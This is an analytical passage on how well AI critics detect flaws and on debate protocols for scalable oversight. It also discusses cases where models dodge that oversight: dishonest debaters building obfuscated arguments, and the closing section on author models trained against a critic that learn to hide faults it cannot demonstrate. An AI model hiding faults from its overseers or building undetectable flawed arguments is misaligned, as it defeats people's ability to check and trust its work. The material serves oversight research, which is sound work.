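FindTheFlaws, a collection of five datasets by Recchia and colleagues, can be used for this kind of test outside programming contests. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and contain long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. The best models named the experts' error in 87% of the flawed mathematics solutions, 80% of the flawed medical answers and 69% of the flawed answers to graduate-level science questions.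 Under the assumptions above, if a critic with a 69% detection rate finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 12%. Raising the false-alarm rate f from 1% to 10% increases that chance only to 13%.

People who search with a critic's help also miss planted flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to write summaries with a hidden flaw. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see a model's critiques.

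Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Whoever plants a fault understands it, so a critic of similar ability probably can too, but a natural fault may come from a misunderstanding that the critic shares. A planted fault may also clash with the sound work around it, while natural errors by strong models often fit the rest of the argument. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults are partly artificial and may differ from the errors of a deceptive model.

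Careful selection can reverse this, as it did with the bugs that contractors inserted to test CriticGPT. To make sure these bugs weren't obvious, McAleese and colleagues trained models to detect tampering in code, and small models did poorly.

The natural bugs in their comparison were easier to detect partly because a person had already caught them. Any collection of known natural faults has this bias, since it can't include faults that nobody has noticed. A detection rate measured on known faults therefore probably overstates how often a critic will catch the faults that people most need it to find.

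### Searching again

Repeated searches help a lot if their misses are independent. If a critic finds 60% of faults in one search, five independent searches would all miss only about 1% of faults, and the chance of a fault after five searches that find nothing would be about 0.5%.

Now suppose the same critic has a 90% chance of finding each of two thirds of all faults in any one search, and never finds the remaining third. Its detection rate in a single search is still 60%, but five searches raise it only to 67%. The chance of a fault after five searches that find nothing is 13%, compared with 15% after one.

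Real critics have such blind spots. Ospanov and colleagues describe a proof that applied Hall's theorem, a result about matching, to a wrongly defined graph. This error invalidated the rest of the argument, but the model grading the proof scored each part separately and gave credit for the later steps. Repeated attempts gave nearly the same grade, so a majority vote would have been wrong too.

A misleading prompt can also create a blind spot. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models wrote tests for programs after reading a false premise about sorted lists. Their tests included an unsorted list, the kind of input that would have exposed the problem, 10 to 19 percentage points less often than without the premise. Similarly, a comment in `largest` that all the numbers are positive might make every search less likely to include [-3, -1].

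Using different critics should reduce the overlap between misses. One reason to avoid the model that wrote the work is that, in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own reasoning than on other models'. Developers can measure the remaining overlap by running the whole series of searches on the planted faults, instead of calculating the combined detection rate from a single search.

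### A rejection without a reason

A critic may also reject a solution and fail to supply a witness. The worked example gives a rough idea of what such a rejection is worth. The critic there rejected 85% of the faulty solutions and 15% of the correct ones, and accepted witnesses covered 60% and 1%. If it rejects every solution for which it submits a witness, its 1,000 solutions divide like this:

| Critic's output | Faulty | Correct | Chance of a fault |
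|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection with an accepted witness | 180 | 7 | 96% |
| Rejection without one | 75 | 98 | 43% |
| Acceptance | 45 | 595 | 7% |

A rejected solution has a 43% chance of a fault when the critic gives no counterexample, compared with 71% across all rejections. The verdict is still useful without a counterexample, because it separates a group in which nearly half the solutions are faulty from one in which few are. A reader who ignored the verdict would assign every solution in the last two rows the same 15% chance of a fault.

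This is only useful if the critic can recognise faults that it can't state. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's ability to produce answers, to tell good answers from bad ones, and to say what was wrong with them. They trained each model on all three tasks together, so that what it knew in one role should have been available in the others. They then measured the quality of the answers that each ability produced:

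- Generation: the model writes one answer.
- Discrimination: the model writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the one with the lower estimate.
- Critique: the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the faults are, and keeps the answer with the less serious fault. On artificial tasks, a program makes this judgement.

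Discrimination selected better answers than critique on two of the tasks, summarising one aspect of a text and 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem. Critique did better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions. If a model could state every flaw it recognised, critique should have worked at least as well as discrimination on all four tasks, especially since the person or program discarded false criticisms.

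The 3-SAT result is striking because a critique only had to name one clause of the formula that the model's choice of true and false values made false. The model could sometimes detect that its choice was wrong without being able to name such a clause.

On summaries, the gap between models' ability to judge quality and their ability to point out flaws stayed about the same across five model sizes. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques. This is the best argument against ignoring verdicts that come without evidence, because a reader who considers only stated faults could miss that knowledge.

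Another explanation they suggest is that, on summaries, the model might have recognised a particular writer's style and learned that this writer made more mistakes. Its verdict would then predict flaws without the model having detected any, and would become unreliable once the writers changed.

### Does the gap persist?

Newer work suggests that the gap between a model's ability to detect a flawed answer and its ability to identify the error depends heavily on the model and the task. On the science questions in FindTheFlaws, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct answers from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

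On contest programs, a critic's rejections can overstate how many faults it detects but cannot demonstrate. The small Qwen model that Deng and colleagues tested without tools rejected far more faulty programs than it could find failing inputs for, but it also rejected most of the correct programs on harder problems. Many of its rejections therefore probably came from a general tendency to reject programs rather than from detecting faults.

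Other researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for knowledge the model doesn't state. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe separated correct from incorrect reasoning by a small Qwen model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. Comparing five of the model's own answers gave only 0.82. Models can also act on such knowledge. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, and the models still reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

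Some of what the model seems to know can be recovered without looking inside it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the gap in its tests to a badly placed threshold. A model may give faulty answers higher error scores than correct ones but set the cut-off for rejection too high, which developers can fix by lowering it. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), using internal activity raised the area under the curve by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions and by less than 0.005 on another task.

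A critic's stated confidence may be a poor substitute for evidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that, for the models and task it studied, stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no test of whether the output looked plausible. "Incorrect, 80% sure" may therefore mean little more than "incorrect". A probe can give a better probability, but it doesn't show where the fault is.

### When nobody can find the flaw

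Sometimes a critic is right that an argument is wrong, but neither the critic nor the argument's author can locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions.

Someone can know that a claim is false without knowing where it fails. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1 by Fermat's little theorem, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9, which covers every possible factor up to its square root. One of these two claims must be false, and a short search shows that 7 is a factor.

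RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A similar test is still quick for this number, but no published method can find its factors in a practical time. An honest debater knows that one half of the dishonest argument is false but can't say which. If the debate continues by halving the range, as in Alice and Bob's dispute about counting primes, the honest debater has to guess the false half every time.

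Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why testing a number is easier than factoring it. The physics arguments worried them more. A dishonest debater can build an argument from many subclaims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument therefore almost certainly has a flaw, but the debater who made it knows no better than the opponent where it is.

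An honest argument can be long and depend on every step. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has only a 5% chance of finding the error, so a flawed argument and a sound one usually look the same to the judge. A critic who says "something here is wrong, but I can't say where" may be right, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct proof.

### Prover-estimator debate

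Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends a claim, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities:

1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's main claim is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates a probability for each.
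3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She divides that subclaim in turn. If Bob's new estimates imply a different probability for it from the one he gave before, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the change and loses when she predicted the opposite.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

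Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice earns very little, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

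An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires her argument to be stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ·ε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies show, and two thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, one wrong study is enough, so ρ is 50. For a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000.

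The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Alice can find a stable argument for the truth, and knows the right answer to every subclaim in it.
- Bob has more computing power than Alice. The amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few.
- Training finds good estimates for Bob. The proof shows that they exist, but its method of constructing them requires the true answers.
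- Human judgement is right in the last round.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. This is safe, but it excludes most long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The definition of stability caused an error in the original main theorem, which the July 2026 version of the paper corrects.

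Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the stability condition but offer a guarantee for each question. In their protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random using calculated weights. With ρ = 4, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, and at least a one in 64 chance of doing so three rounds in a row, so the debate has to be repeated many times. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it relies only on people's judgements and uses no information about how they reach them.

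The practical value of this approach is uncertain. In a comment on the first paper, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide claims into parts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to play Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or to produce nothing informative, though results from one very small model are weak evidence about larger ones.

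### Taste, strategy and forecasts

In some fields, it is normal for a critic to have no evidence that others can check. An editor may be right that a story is dull, or an experienced manager may be right that a plan will fail, without having an argument that would convince anyone else. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

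Breaking the work into smaller questions doesn't always help. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to address climate change. Judging it may require answering complex economic questions, and the answers may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

*DistressBench* (2026), which tested models on replies to people in crisis, shows that verdicts can be more dependable than explanations in such a field. Given a written criterion, models failed to tell a reply that met it from one that didn't in only 4.1% of cases. But when given their own explanation of what a reply lacked, they wrote one that met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

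A critic can't give a counterexample to a probability forecast for a single event, but its verdicts can be tested over many events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a series of events, and a critic says 50% without explaining why. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If half the events happen, the forecaster averages 0.29 and the critic 0.25. It takes about 100 independent events for this difference to reach twice its standard error. We can therefore learn fairly quickly whether to trust a critic's unexplained verdicts on forecasts, but company strategies are few and take years to play out, so there may never be enough cases to test a critic of them.

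### Rewarding only faults that are easy to demonstrate

If developers reward only faults that a critic can demonstrate, the models it reviews also have a reason to fix only those faults. In the longer version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues imagine a debater that has to name the most likely next word in a document. It may favour one word because of statistical patterns that it can't explain, but find another easier to defend. Training it to win debates could teach it to give the second word, even though the first is more accurate.

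Suppose that 300 of 1,000 solutions are faulty and that a critic can demonstrate the fault in 180 of them. If the critic gives no false counterexamples, 820 solutions pass, and 120 of those (15%) are faulty. After training against this critic, the model that writes the solutions avoids 162 of the 180 demonstrable faults. The critic now finds faults in only 18 solutions, but 120 of the 982 that pass (12%) are still faulty. Its detection rate has fallen from 60% to 13% (18 of 138), so anyone still relying on the 60% figure would treat the critic's failure to find a fault as much stronger evidence of correctness than it is.

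The result is worse if the author model learns to hide faults as well as avoid them. If half of the 162 become faults that the critic can't demonstrate, 201 of the 982 solutions that pass are faulty. That is about 20%, a higher share than before training. The critic would report the same 18 faults either way. To detect the difference, developers need cases whose faults were found in other ways, such as through a failure in use or a long expert review, and they need to score the critic's bare verdicts on those cases too.
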